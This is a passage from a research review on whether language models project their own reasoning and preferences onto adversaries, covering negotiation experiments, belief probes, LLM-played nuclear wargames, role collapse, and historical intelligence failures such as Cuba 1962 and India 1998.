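where W(i) is the importance of issue i and V(i, o) is how much the program likes what the offer proposes on that issue. The models had to estimate both. The researchers then ranked every possible deal by the estimated values and compared this ranking with the true one.

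They also tested two classical methods. The frequentist method assumes that negotiators hold firm on what matters to them, so it gives more weight to an issue when a negotiator's position on it stays the same from one offer to the next. The other, Scientist, compares groups of offers instead of single ones. The table gives rank correlations, with the averages across models calculated from the published results.

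| Domain | Conflict between the two sides | Frequentist | Scientist | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.80 (o4-mini) |
| Holiday | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.80 (GPT-4o) |
| Fruit | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.83 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Energy | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 (o4-mini) |
| Island | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.85 (Grok 3) |

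Kuru and colleagues report that the language models generally outperformed the classical methods in most domains. The best model beat them in two domains and tied in two more, but the best model varied by domain, and a negotiator wouldn't know in advance which to use. The average model beat both classical methods only in the car negotiation. Some models were better at estimating how much an offer was worth than at ranking offers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical error in the car negotiation was 0.13, compared with 0.21 for the better classical method.

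These results show that models can infer preferences from behaviour, which they couldn't do if they always substituted their own. They are weaker evidence that models avoid projecting, because the models were observers with no stake in the deal and no assigned preferences to project. The prompt also told them that early offers reveal what a party really wants and that frequent changes mean an issue matters less. Sobotka and colleagues gave no such hints and required immediate answers, and their models often failed to infer an opponent's goals from its moves.

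In the island negotiation, where the two sides' interests conflicted most, the models saw only one side's offers, so they had no other set of preferences in the domain to confuse with the opponent's. Their weak results there are therefore little evidence that models expect shared interests. Kuru and colleagues suggest that a few issues dominated this domain, which favoured the simple method of counting repeated offers.

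*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that models infer preferences from choices that don't reveal them, and then adopt those preferences themselves. For example, someone who takes two dollars instead of one yen hasn't shown which currency they like, because two dollars are worth more. This error is the reverse of projection, in which a model attributes its own preferences to other people.

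Some researchers estimate the opponent's preferences outside the model's ordinary reasoning. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026), a program keeps a list of possible preferences and updates their probabilities by Bayes's rule, using the opponent's offers and a language model's reading of the opponent's messages. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) trains a smaller model to report such probabilities so people can check them after each turn.

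### Representations of self and other inside a model

Mirror-imaging also includes assuming that an adversary perceives what the assessor perceives. Psychologists test for this with false-belief stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk while Noor isn't looking. The reader knows about the swap, but Noor still believes the jug contains oat milk.

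Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked inside Mistral-7B, a small open model, for both its own point of view and a story character's. They trained probes on the activity of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. One set predicted whether a statement was true given everything in the story, and the other predicted whether the main character would believe it. Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most probes for the character's belief did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

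The model therefore had separate information about the character's belief but often failed to use it. On false-belief questions with two possible answers, it was right 33% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it tended to answer as if the character had the same information it did. Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activity of selected heads in the direction the probes associated with "true for the character, false in fact". Accuracy rose to 66% on false-belief questions but fell from 95% to 85% on stories in which the character knew the truth. Random changes of the same kind had almost no effect.

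In a second small model, DeepSeek-7B, false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%, so the intervention mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another. Calling the full-information view the model's "own" belief is also a stretch, because the probes detect only what follows from the story.

By then, larger models had mostly overcome the simplest form of this error. GPT-4 scored 98% on the same false-belief questions. But when it had to infer a character's belief from the character's actions, it scored 86% if the belief was true and only 53% if it was false. An analyst who infers an adversary's beliefs from observed behaviour faces this harder problem.

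*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that a model that also processes video has attention heads that track a character's beliefs. Researchers have studied newer models mainly through their behaviour. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), models that answered without reasoning first were worse at tracking their own knowledge than that of others, but this gap was much smaller in models that reasoned first. A model that represents others better than itself probably isn't working out their beliefs by copying its own. However, these experiments all concern beliefs about facts, and a model could track what an opponent knows but misjudge what the opponent wants.

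## Wargames and crisis simulations in which models play the adversary

Whoever plays the adversary in a wargame has to decide what that adversary wants, what it knows and how far ahead it thinks, then act on those judgments against an opponent. Armed forces usually give this role to a red team of their own people, and some researchers now give it to a language model. These simulations are closer to real adversary assessment than a guessing game is, but they are harder to learn from. Nobody knows the right move in an invented nuclear crisis, and several things usually change at once between games. Most of these researchers also recorded how far the models escalated, which is little evidence of what the models expected the other side to do.

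### The first experiments and their successors

Much of the later work responds to a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how eight "nation agents", each a language model with its own national identity and history, went through a 14-day crisis that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or neither. The agents chose from 27 preset options, ranging from negotiating to starting a conflict. The team's policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and that some used nuclear weapons. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. No people played the same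 game, so the result doesn't show whether the models were more warlike than human players would have been.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts. More than 100 national-security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and language models simulated the teams' responses in separate runs. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted significantly when details of the scenario changed. This is weak evidence about projection, because a model that acts more aggressively than an expert may have misjudged the adversary, or may have judged the adversary as the expert did and accepted more risk.

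Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave the same geopolitical scenarios to human participants and to versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and Grok. Nearly all participants, human and model, chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Gemini and Claude escalated the most, ChatGPT stayed comparatively stable, and the human participants were in between. It is therefore no longer accurate, if it ever was, to describe language models as a group as more aggressive than people.

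Other successors test how much the description of a crisis changes a model's moves. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) repeats each question with the answers in random order and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) collected 108,427 actions in a simulated dispute over Greenland and found that normative framing strongly reduced escalation. If framing alone can change escalation that much, a single wargame run is weak evidence of how a model would usually play the adversary, and even weaker evidence of how the adversary would act.

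### What models forecast in Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash directly what they expected of each other. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once. The seven scenarios ranged from a test of alliance credibility to the threat of a first strike, and 12 of the games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. The study had no human comparison group.

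Each turn had three steps. A model first assessed its situation, its opponent and its own abilities, and then forecast the opponent's next action. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. Each of the 30 possible actions had a score that the models couldn't see, such as −95 for complete surrender, 0 for returning to the start line, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war.

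Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The next table summarises about 650 forecasts, in points on that scale. A positive average error means opponents went further, on average, than the model forecast.

| Model | Average size of miss | Average error | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more |
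|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint and Gemini too much aggression, while Claude's errors roughly cancelled out. Payne calls the models generally accurate, but the scale makes it easier for forecasts to score as accurate at the lower end. All the conventional options lie between 3 and 100, so a model that forecast border incursions (50) and faced all-out conventional war (100) was within 50 points. Once nuclear weapons were in use, a forecast that missed by a single step was usually off by 100 points or more. The percentages would be more informative if compared with those of a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last action.

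GPT-5.2's errors look like projection, because it was also the most restrained player when there was no deadline. Payne's figures allow a rough check. The fourth column of the next table estimates what each model's average error would have been if it had forecast that its opponent would do whatever the model itself usually did in that type of game. The estimates use the published averages and game lengths, and assume that a model's average action didn't depend on whom it faced.

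| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Expected error under full projection | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | About −45 | −6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | About +40 | +43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | About −10 | −55 |

GPT-5.2 fits the projection hypothesis almost exactly, but the other two models don't fit it at all. Claude and Gemini acted at nearly the same average level but made quite different forecasting errors, so a model's own behaviour can't be the general explanation for its forecasts. GPT-5.2's match is also a single number, which other causes could produce. A model that has read about eighty years of crises in which nobody used a nuclear weapon might reasonably expect restraint, whatever it would do itself. That expectation would be a learned belief rather than projection, and it would predict Claude's behaviour poorly.

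Payne also finds projection in what GPT-5.2 wrote. Claude often went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne calls this "pure projection", arguing that GPT-5.2 valued consistency and could not imagine an opponent choosing to break its word. That is possible, but the prompt had asked every model how well its opponent reasoned about its own abilities, so GPT-5.2's remark on Claude's self-knowledge answered that question. GPT-5.2 could also imagine an opponent breaking its word on purpose, since at a later turn of a game of the same type it wrote that Claude would "jump rungs when it suits them".

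In Payne's second example, GPT-5.2 suggested that Claude might be overestimating how much its nuclear signals constrained the other side. Payne interprets this as GPT-5.2 attributing to Claude mistakes that GPT-5.2 itself would try to avoid. But thinking that an opponent has made a mistake one would avoid is different from assuming that it reasons the same way. Both examples fit a low opinion of Claude's judgment at least as well as they fit projection, and Payne says that projection occurred only occasionally.

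The most damaging forecasting errors had little to do with projection. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of games with one, partly because its opponents had learned to expect restraint. Near the end of one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead and forecast that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration (250). GPT-5.2 instead threatened to strike major cities (850) and won. Claude had gone at least that far in 64% of its own games, so projecting its own behavior onto GPT-5.2 would have produced a better forecast.

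Gemini made the same kind of error on turn 19 of a 20-turn game about the survival of its regime, when it forecast all-out conventional war (100). GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725), which the simulation's rule for random accidents then turned into strategic nuclear war. Nobody could have forecast the accident, but Gemini had wrongly ruled out the tactical strikes as well. It had inferred from GPT-5.2's earlier bluffs that GPT-5.2 wouldn't cross the nuclear threshold, and the approaching deadline had made those bluffs a poor guide to its next move. In both cases, the forecasting model relied too heavily on its opponent's past behavior, whereas the usual remedy for mirror-imaging is to study that behavior more closely.

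### Forecasting opponents that imitate people

All of Payne's opponents were language models, so the forecasts don't show how well a model would anticipate people. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) comes closer to testing this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers write their orders in secret and reveal them together. DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, controlled six powers. An agent playing the seventh first tried out its plans in a language model's simulation of the game, then replayed the same orders in the real game.

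The language models overestimated how well the plans would work. They also misjudged the effects of actions that nobody had taken. Models with extra training on the task made far smaller errors of this kind once they knew what the other powers were doing, so much of their difficulty came from predicting what those powers would do.

Random errors in the model's estimates could produce this result even if the model didn't imagine opponents as too accommodating. The top-ranked plan will often be one whose error happened to be favourable, and the more plans an agent compares, the more it overestimates the one it ranks highest. When the other powers' moves were unknown, the predicted gain did grow with the number of candidate plans, while the real gain didn't. A staff officer who asks a model to pick the best of 20 operations against an adversary would face the same problem even if the model had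 no tendency to project its own reasoning onto that adversary.

### Who sets the adversary's goals

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that took the stronger action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Some of the prompts also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, both leaders were told that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. A model might therefore have used nuclear weapons because it understood these incentives.

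League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame that points the same way. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute that turned into a military crisis, and AI players ran both. The players could write any move they liked. League and Dawson tried three versions, with a few runs of each:

- In the first, the players set their own aims. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations.
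- In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations.
- In the third, Red had an explicit objective, which was to resolve the dispute on its own terms. This version led to nuclear use.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks a few months earlier, had attributed escalation to the models' training text, which is full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy and contains much less about how crises wind down. League and Dawson suggest instead that escalation comes from the game's objectives, but they say a few runs can't decide between the two explanations. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways, with free-form moves and no set goals, and they don't know which difference mattered. The explanations could both be right, since a model might learn from its training text that states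 use force to pursue objectives, and apply that only when it is given an objective. Schneider and McSpadden (2026), in *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, discuss another pattern, in which models tend to escalate once the stakes become open-ended.

For adversary assessment, the source of Red's goals matters more. In the first two versions the models had to supply the goals and, with nothing else to go on, may have given Red aims that were reasonable by their own standards. That would be preference projection, and it would make Red look safer than a real government with a grievance. In the third version, League and Dawson supplied the goal. An analyst who does this gets a Red that pursues what the analyst thinks Red wants, so the analyst's own mirror-imaging can enter through the prompt even if the model adds none.

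### Role collapse

Projection is one possible reason that a model playing a foreign leader might sound like itself. Another is role collapse, in which the model stops playing its assigned character and falls back on its own habits. Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl (2026) list role collapse among five failure modes. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) had earlier discussed open-ended wargames, in which players can propose any move and so have to supply the character's behaviour themselves.

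Projection is a mistaken belief about the adversary. Role collapse doesn't require one, because a model could correctly predict that a general would reject a ceasefire and still accept it when playing the general. Researchers could check for role collapse by giving the model the same decision twice, once to make in character and once to forecast as an outsider. If the model forecasts a refusal but accepts in character, the role has collapsed. If it forecasts acceptance, accepts in character, and would also accept on its own behalf, projection is the more likely explanation, although the general might really accept.

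Nobody seems to have run this check on a wargame. The closest evidence comes from Wedgwood and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched foreign respondents' survey answers more closely when they predicted a person's answer than when they answered as that person. So some of what looks like projection in role-play is probably a failure to stay in the role.

Payne's games show that a model's own habits can strongly influence how it plays an assigned leader. State Alpha's leader was a cautious, image-conscious president who wanted to avoid war, and State Beta's was an unpredictable premier with a high tolerance for risk. The models swapped sides from game to game, and Payne reports that each kept its distinctive style whichever leader it played. Payne also sees parallels with the styles of earlier models from the same companies in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, and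 took them as reassurance that the Cold War setting had not dictated the results. But the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the description of the leader, which is a reason to doubt that the games show what the premier would do.

The models could sound in character while this was happening, so a reader who judged the role-play by its prose would have thought it a success. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that its "intellectual approach" might make it overconfident, which echoes the president's profile. But in the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike, which fits poorly with the president's caution.

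Researchers disagree about how a model behaves once its assigned character collapses. *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026) describes simulated historical figures who abandon their identities and drift into agreement with one another. It attributes this to training that rewards helpful, conflict-avoiding answers and to the growing weight of the other speaker's words as a conversation goes on. Payne's GPT-5.2 partly fits this description, since in 40 turns against a copy of itself it never went beyond nuclear signalling (125), even though one side was slowly losing territory. Claude and Gemini don't fit it, because they readily used nuclear weapons and never made a concession. If role collapse means a return to the model's own habits, those habits differ between models and aren't always agreeable.

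*Deterministic Narrative Gravity* also describes a misreading that neither role collapse nor projection would explain. A technical fault gave one character an empty turn, and the model playing the other took it for a "hostile and contemptuous silence". The model stayed in character and continued the scene.

*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) measured a related problem, persona collapse, in populations of simulated people. None of the eight models it tested matched the variety of a human reference group. Some produced personas that clustered together or covered only a small part of the human range, while others produced personas that varied a lot, but in ways that people don't. Creating more personas with the same model didn't help, and larger models in one family did no better than smaller ones. Most of the models were open-weight systems with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, so the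 frontier models that would play an adversary today may do better. If they don't, a planner who has a model play a differently described general in each wargame will face far less variety among opponents than among the descriptions.

### Changing only the adversary

When researchers changed only the description of the opponents in the beauty contest, the models' guesses changed a lot. An equivalent wargame would change only the adversary's nationality, doctrine or leader, keeping the crisis, the forces and the available moves fixed. No published wargame appears to have used exactly this design and also recorded what the models expected the adversary to do.

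When Payne swapped the sides that models played, the leader's profile, the armed forces and the roles of aggressor and defender all changed at once. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) showed models written profiles of six invented nations on every turn, and reports that these profiles were central to how each agent behaved. This seems to conflict with Payne's finding that a model's style persisted when the leader changed. The findings could both be true if models respond more to a nation's circumstances than to a leader's temperament, but neither experiment separates these factors.

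*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* puts real states in the role of decision-maker, so it varies the decision-maker rather than the adversary. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English and tests whether another language's associations can strengthen restraint. Changing the language may alter how the model sees itself, its opponent and the expected answer, so an effect would be hard to attribute to any one of these.

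League and Dawson's second version added just a set of weapons to Red, and their third added just an objective. Only the objective seems to have made much difference. Even this result is tentative, because they ran each version only a few times and the AI players for Red and Blue were both free to react.

Payne's three-step turn would suit a better experiment because it records the model's forecast before the model acts. Researchers could describe the model's own leader and the opposing leader as either cautious or reckless, and run all four combinations many times. A model that takes the adversary's description into account should forecast more aggression from a reckless opponent, whichever leader it is playing. If it forecast more aggression when only its own leader was made reckless, it might be attributing its assigned character to the other side. Some increase would be justified, however,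 because a sensible opponent may well escalate against a reckless leader, so researchers should start with the first turn and hide the model's own profile from the opponent. If neither description changed the model's actions, the role-play would have failed and the experiment could not test for projection.

### Human red teams and odd decision-makers

People who use models to play the adversary can point out that human red teams are also flawed. American officers on a red team have usually had the same training and read the same doctrine as the officers they play against. Heuer's examples of mirror-imaging all involved people whose job was to understand foreigners. A model that projects its own reasoning might still be an improvement if it does so less than a human red team.

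League and Dawson add that human players bring biases from their backgrounds that are difficult to assess, have good and bad days, and feel pressure to act in a game when a real government might wait. Few wargames are run often enough to separate these effects from what is being studied. AI players can repeat a game hundreds of times, although League and Dawson also list their faults, including stating invented facts with high confidence. CIA's *Snow Globe* (2025), an article from the agency's journal, argues for AI-enabled war games because intelligence officers need to learn how to work with AI, and a game is a safer place for trial and error than a real operation.

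George Mason University's National Security Institute (NSI) tried an AI adversary in a wargame about NATO's defence of the Arctic. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NSI's report on the game, says that earlier work mostly treated AI as an assistant to human decision-makers, and that the designers wanted to see whether it could be a player. They concluded that a credible AI adversary needs transparent decision logic and a detailed account of its strategic objectives. They also want future systems to include leadership dynamics, institutional constraints and strategic culture. These factors make governments behave differently from one another, so the need to add them suggests that the AI adversary was still rather generic.

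Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that such additions would be enough. In matrix wargames, players propose actions and argue over what should follow. Cohen thinks that even a model that could mirror human decision-making in these games wouldn't capture how weird people are. Human players resent the person running the game or favor another player. They forget things in ways nobody understands well, and they know far less than a language model does. In Cohen's view, these defects make a wargame more like a war, because real decision-makers have them too.

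Cohen offers no experiment, and the prediction that models will *never* match a professional wargamer is stronger than the argument supports. But the results on persona collapse support part of the argument. An adversary assessment has to cover unlikely choices as well as the typical one, and a model that correctly predicts what the average general would do could still miss one who orders an attack because a rival has insulted him.

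The argument also counts against human red teams, though less heavily. An American colonel's grudge against the umpire is real, but a Russian or Chinese commander would have a different one, so the colonel's makes the game more realistic only in a general way. Human red teams do offer variety, because the next team will have different grudges and blind spots. A thousand runs of one model may all share a blind spot, in which case their agreement would look like stronger evidence than it is.

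Panda and Reddie responded to Payne's study by arguing that a wargame played by language models produces data about language models. The same reasoning applies to American officers, whose wargames produce data about how American officers think. To find out whether the models or the officers project more, researchers would need to have both forecast the same decisions by a real adversary, made after the models' training ended, and then compare the forecasts with what the adversary did.

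## How these errors would distort an assessment of an adversary

Human analysts have forecast the decisions of real governments for decades, and the US government has published detailed accounts of some forecasts that failed.

### What mirror-imaging has cost human analysts

On 19 September 1962, US intelligence agencies approved CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), which estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles on the island. Its drafters believed the Soviets valued their position in Cuba mainly for its political advantages and were sending weapons to protect Fidel Castro's government. The drafters accepted that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage. But they thought such a move "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and expected the Soviets to see that it might provoke an American attack. On 14 October,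 American U-2 aircraft photographed the missile sites.

Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the estimate, explains in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles and so reasoned from what they knew. The Soviets had been cautious in earlier crises, Americans were furious about Castro, and Moscow must have known it. The analysts missed the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba, he writes, "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

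Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, finds mirror-imaging in this reasoning. The analysts imagined a Soviet leader who was essentially "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" and who understood American public opinion, but nobody seems to have checked whether Khrushchev did understand it. According to Smith, Khrushchev expected the missiles, once operational, to stop the United States from acting.

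The analysts therefore projected onto Khrushchev their own perception of how the United States would respond. They were right about how many steps ahead he thought, since he did consider the American reaction, but he came to a different answer. They were also mostly right about his goal, since in Smith's account he was chiefly worried about losing Cuba to an invasion. Kent points out that the analysts' perception of the American response was correct, as the Soviets discovered when they had to back down. But to predict what the Soviet government would do, the analysts needed to know what it falsely believed about that response.

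Mirror-imaging wasn't the only cause. The CIA's inspector general later found just eight reports from the ground that pointed to the missiles, and none had arrived by the time the agencies approved the estimate. Kent also says that hundreds of other estimates resting on similar assumptions turned out right. People study the failures, so a famous one can't show how often assuming a sensible adversary is a mistake.

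The second case is India's nuclear tests of May 1998, which the CIA failed to predict. In *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, Tenet (1998) said, "We did not get it right. Period." Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the failure and explained it to reporters in a briefing that CIA (1998) published. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which had just come to power, had set out its aims in its election platform. American officials assumed that the party would forget parts of its platform once in office, as Western politicians often do. They also couldn't see why any government would give up economic advantages to conduct a test.

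Jeremiah called this an "everybody thinks like us" mindset. The question about economic advantages is a pure case of preference projection, because the Americans judged the consequences of a test by their own priorities. Again, there were other causes. India hid its preparations well, its officials said publicly that they would not test, and the CIA had only one analyst regularly assigned to the subject. Jeremiah divided the blame about equally between American failings and Indian secrecy.

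The harm these errors caused is harder to judge. Jeremiah didn't think better intelligence would have prevented the tests, and Kent doubted that a revised estimate in early October 1962 would have led the government to act. In both cases, the clearest harm was the loss of time to prepare.

### How agencies use language models now

The closest known match to adversary assessment is a CIA chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. It is described in The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. The tool supports the agency's older practice of profiling leaders to predict what they will do. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had built it. The report does not cover whether the virtual leaders' answers resemble what the real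 leaders later do.

The CIA also plans to use AI to help write its assessments. In an April 2026 speech covered in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), deputy director Michael Ellis said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently produced its first AI-generated intelligence report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human took part in writing it, and that Ellis expected the coworkers to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

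The US Air Force intends to use AI on both sides of its wargames. On 30 November 2026, Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said that the tools it uses to explore options for the American side "apply equally well on the 'red' side". *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) also reports his suggestion that personas of commanders could help simulate the fog of war. Niewood acknowledged the risk of mirror-imaging, warning that "adversaries may think differently than we do". A year earlier, the Air Force had asked companies for systems in which AI agents represent every entity in a game.

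Not every AI adversary involves a language model. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a planned contest between US service members and an AI-controlled opponent, but the language model it mentions is part of the tool for reviewing games afterwards.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude during Operation Epic Fury, through Palantir's Maven system. That doesn't establish that anyone asked Claude what the enemy would do next.

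In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) imagine teams of people and AI that continually shape an adversary's behaviour through subtle interventions. The three, two CIA staff and a retired officer writing in a personal capacity, say the AI advances this would require are still to come. An intervention based on the wrong picture of the adversary could do more harm than a mistaken report, because somebody has already acted on the error.

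### What each error would do to the assessment

An assessor who credits an adversary with too much foresight will tend to mistake its accidents for deliberate acts. Suppose a rival's patrol boat crosses a disputed line at sea. If navigation errors cause such a crossing in 5% of weeks and deliberate probes cause one in 2% of weeks, the chance that this crossing was deliberate is 2/(2 + 5), or about 29%. If the assessor wrongly believes that the navy rarely makes mistakes and puts errors at 0.5% of weeks, the estimate rises to 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%, and the assessor will judge a probable mistake to be a probable provocation.

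Before an event, the belief that an adversary rarely errs has the opposite effect, because it leads analysts to rule out moves that would be errors, as Kent's office did in 1962. A model that overestimates how rational people are, as models did when predicting choices between gambles, could therefore underestimate the threat before an event and overestimate it afterwards.

Adversaries make this mistake too. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reports that Saddam Hussein misread American intentions before the 2003 invasion partly because he greatly overestimated the CIA's ability to spy. A government that believes its opponent already knows its secrets will read the opponent's behaviour as a response to them.

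Too little attributed depth mostly makes an assessor easy to deceive. India knew roughly what American satellites looked for, partly because the United States had confronted it with evidence of test preparations in 1995 and 1996. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% chance that a country is preparing a test, and believes satellites would spot the preparations 80% of the time. If the satellites see nothing, the chance falls to

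(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 8%

But if the country has worked out what the satellites can see, and the satellites would catch its preparations only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 26%. An analyst who doesn't allow for the country's reasoning about the satellites will be reassured when the deception succeeds.

A model that attributes the same depth of reasoning to every adversary can be right on average and still be of little use, because the reader wants to know how adversaries differ. It would treat a cautious committee and an impulsive dictator as equally far-sighted. Current models adjust to a description of the opponent, as the beauty contest experiments showed, so this error is most likely when the differences appear only in a record of past behaviour.

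A model's defaults matter most when little is known about the adversary. The model might fill gaps in an assessment by assuming equilibrium play, as some models did in the beauty contest when the prompt didn't describe the opponent. It would probably write this as fluently as it writes about a well-documented government. These adversaries also have the fewest human experts, so there may be nobody to object. At the event where Niewood spoke, the retired general David Deptula suggested that simulating Chinese decision-making would be especially useful because China has fought no recent major war for Americans to observe. But the lack of a recent war also leaves little evidence to correct the simulation's defaults.

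A long description can have the same gap if it covers the wrong things. The former CIA official Mark Lowenthal told AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals, that the agency's 2002 estimate on Iraq failed because "we thought about Iraq as a bunch of weapons systems" and not as a place. If a prompt lists an adversary's missiles and brigades but leaves out its politics, the model may fill in the politics itself.

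Projected values can distort judgments about both threats and offers. A model that wrongly assumes a government cares about growth as much as a Western finance ministry does will overestimate how much the threat of sanctions would sway that government. Some models default to even splits, and might advise a negotiator to offer a compromise that the other side finds humiliating.

### Two targets and one guard

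A small example shows how much a defender can lose through these errors. An attacker chooses between two targets, worth 10 and 6 to the defender, who can guard only one. The defender loses the target's full value if the attacker chooses the unguarded one, and loses nothing if the attack is on the guarded one, because it fails.

If the defender guards the first target with probability q, the average loss is 10 × (1 − q) when the attacker goes for the first target and 6q when it goes for the second. The defender's equilibrium strategy is q = 0.625, which makes the two equal, so the average loss is 3.75 whichever target the attacker chooses. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is to go for the first, richer target only 37.5% of the time, because it expects to find a guard there.

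Suppose the real attacker doesn't think about the defender and goes for the richer target 80% of the time. The defender then loses an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 by guarding the richer target, 0.8 × 10 = 8 by guarding the other, and still 3.75 by playing the equilibrium mix.

The next table shows what happens when the defender attributes different depths of reasoning to this attacker. The assumption is that a level-0 attacker picks the richer target and a level-0 defender guards it.

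| Depth credited to the attacker | Target the defender expects | Target the defender guards | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | First | First | 1.2 |
| 1 | Second | Second | 8 |
| 2 | Second | Second | 8 |
| 3 | First | First | 1.2 |
| 4 | First | First | 1.2 |
| Fully rational | Either | First, with probability 0.625 | 3.75 |

A defender who treats the attacker as fully rational gives up an advantage, losing 2.55 more than with the best choice, but limits how much they can lose. Misjudging the attacker's reasoning by one step is far worse. A defender who thinks "they will expect us at the first target" and guards the second loses more than twice as much as one who uses the equilibrium calculation, and more than six times as much as one who assumes the attacker has no foresight. The table also shows that a good result proves little about the reasoning behind it, because a defender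 who assumes the attacker reasons three steps ahead does perfectly well.

Underestimating the attacker does less damage here. If the attacker does expect a guard at the first target and goes for the second 80% of the time, a defender who guards the first loses 4.8, compared with 2 for guarding the second. The damage is smaller only because the second target is worth less, so this example doesn't justify a general assumption that opponents reason shallowly.

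The cap of 3.75 also holds when the defender projects its own values onto the attacker. The defender calculates it from its own losses, so it holds even if the attacker cares most about the second target for reasons the defender would never guess. But the list of targets must be complete. If the attacker hits a third site worth 9 that the defender left off the list, the defender loses 9. The cap applies only to the average loss over many attacks, and in any single attack the defender loses 0, 6 or 10. The defender must also randomise. A planner who treats 0.625 as a reason to guard the first target every time will lose 6 to an attacker who notices.

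### When many analysts consult the same model

An agency with many analysts can usually rely on some of their mistakes cancelling out. If they all consult one model, its mistakes don't cancel. Suppose each analyst gives the model's estimate a weight of w, so that

analyst's error = (1 − w) × own error + w × model's error

and suppose that the model is as accurate as a typical analyst and that everyone's own errors are independent. The table gives the typical size of the error, with an analyst working alone set at 1.

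| Weight on the model | One analyst | Average of 20 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

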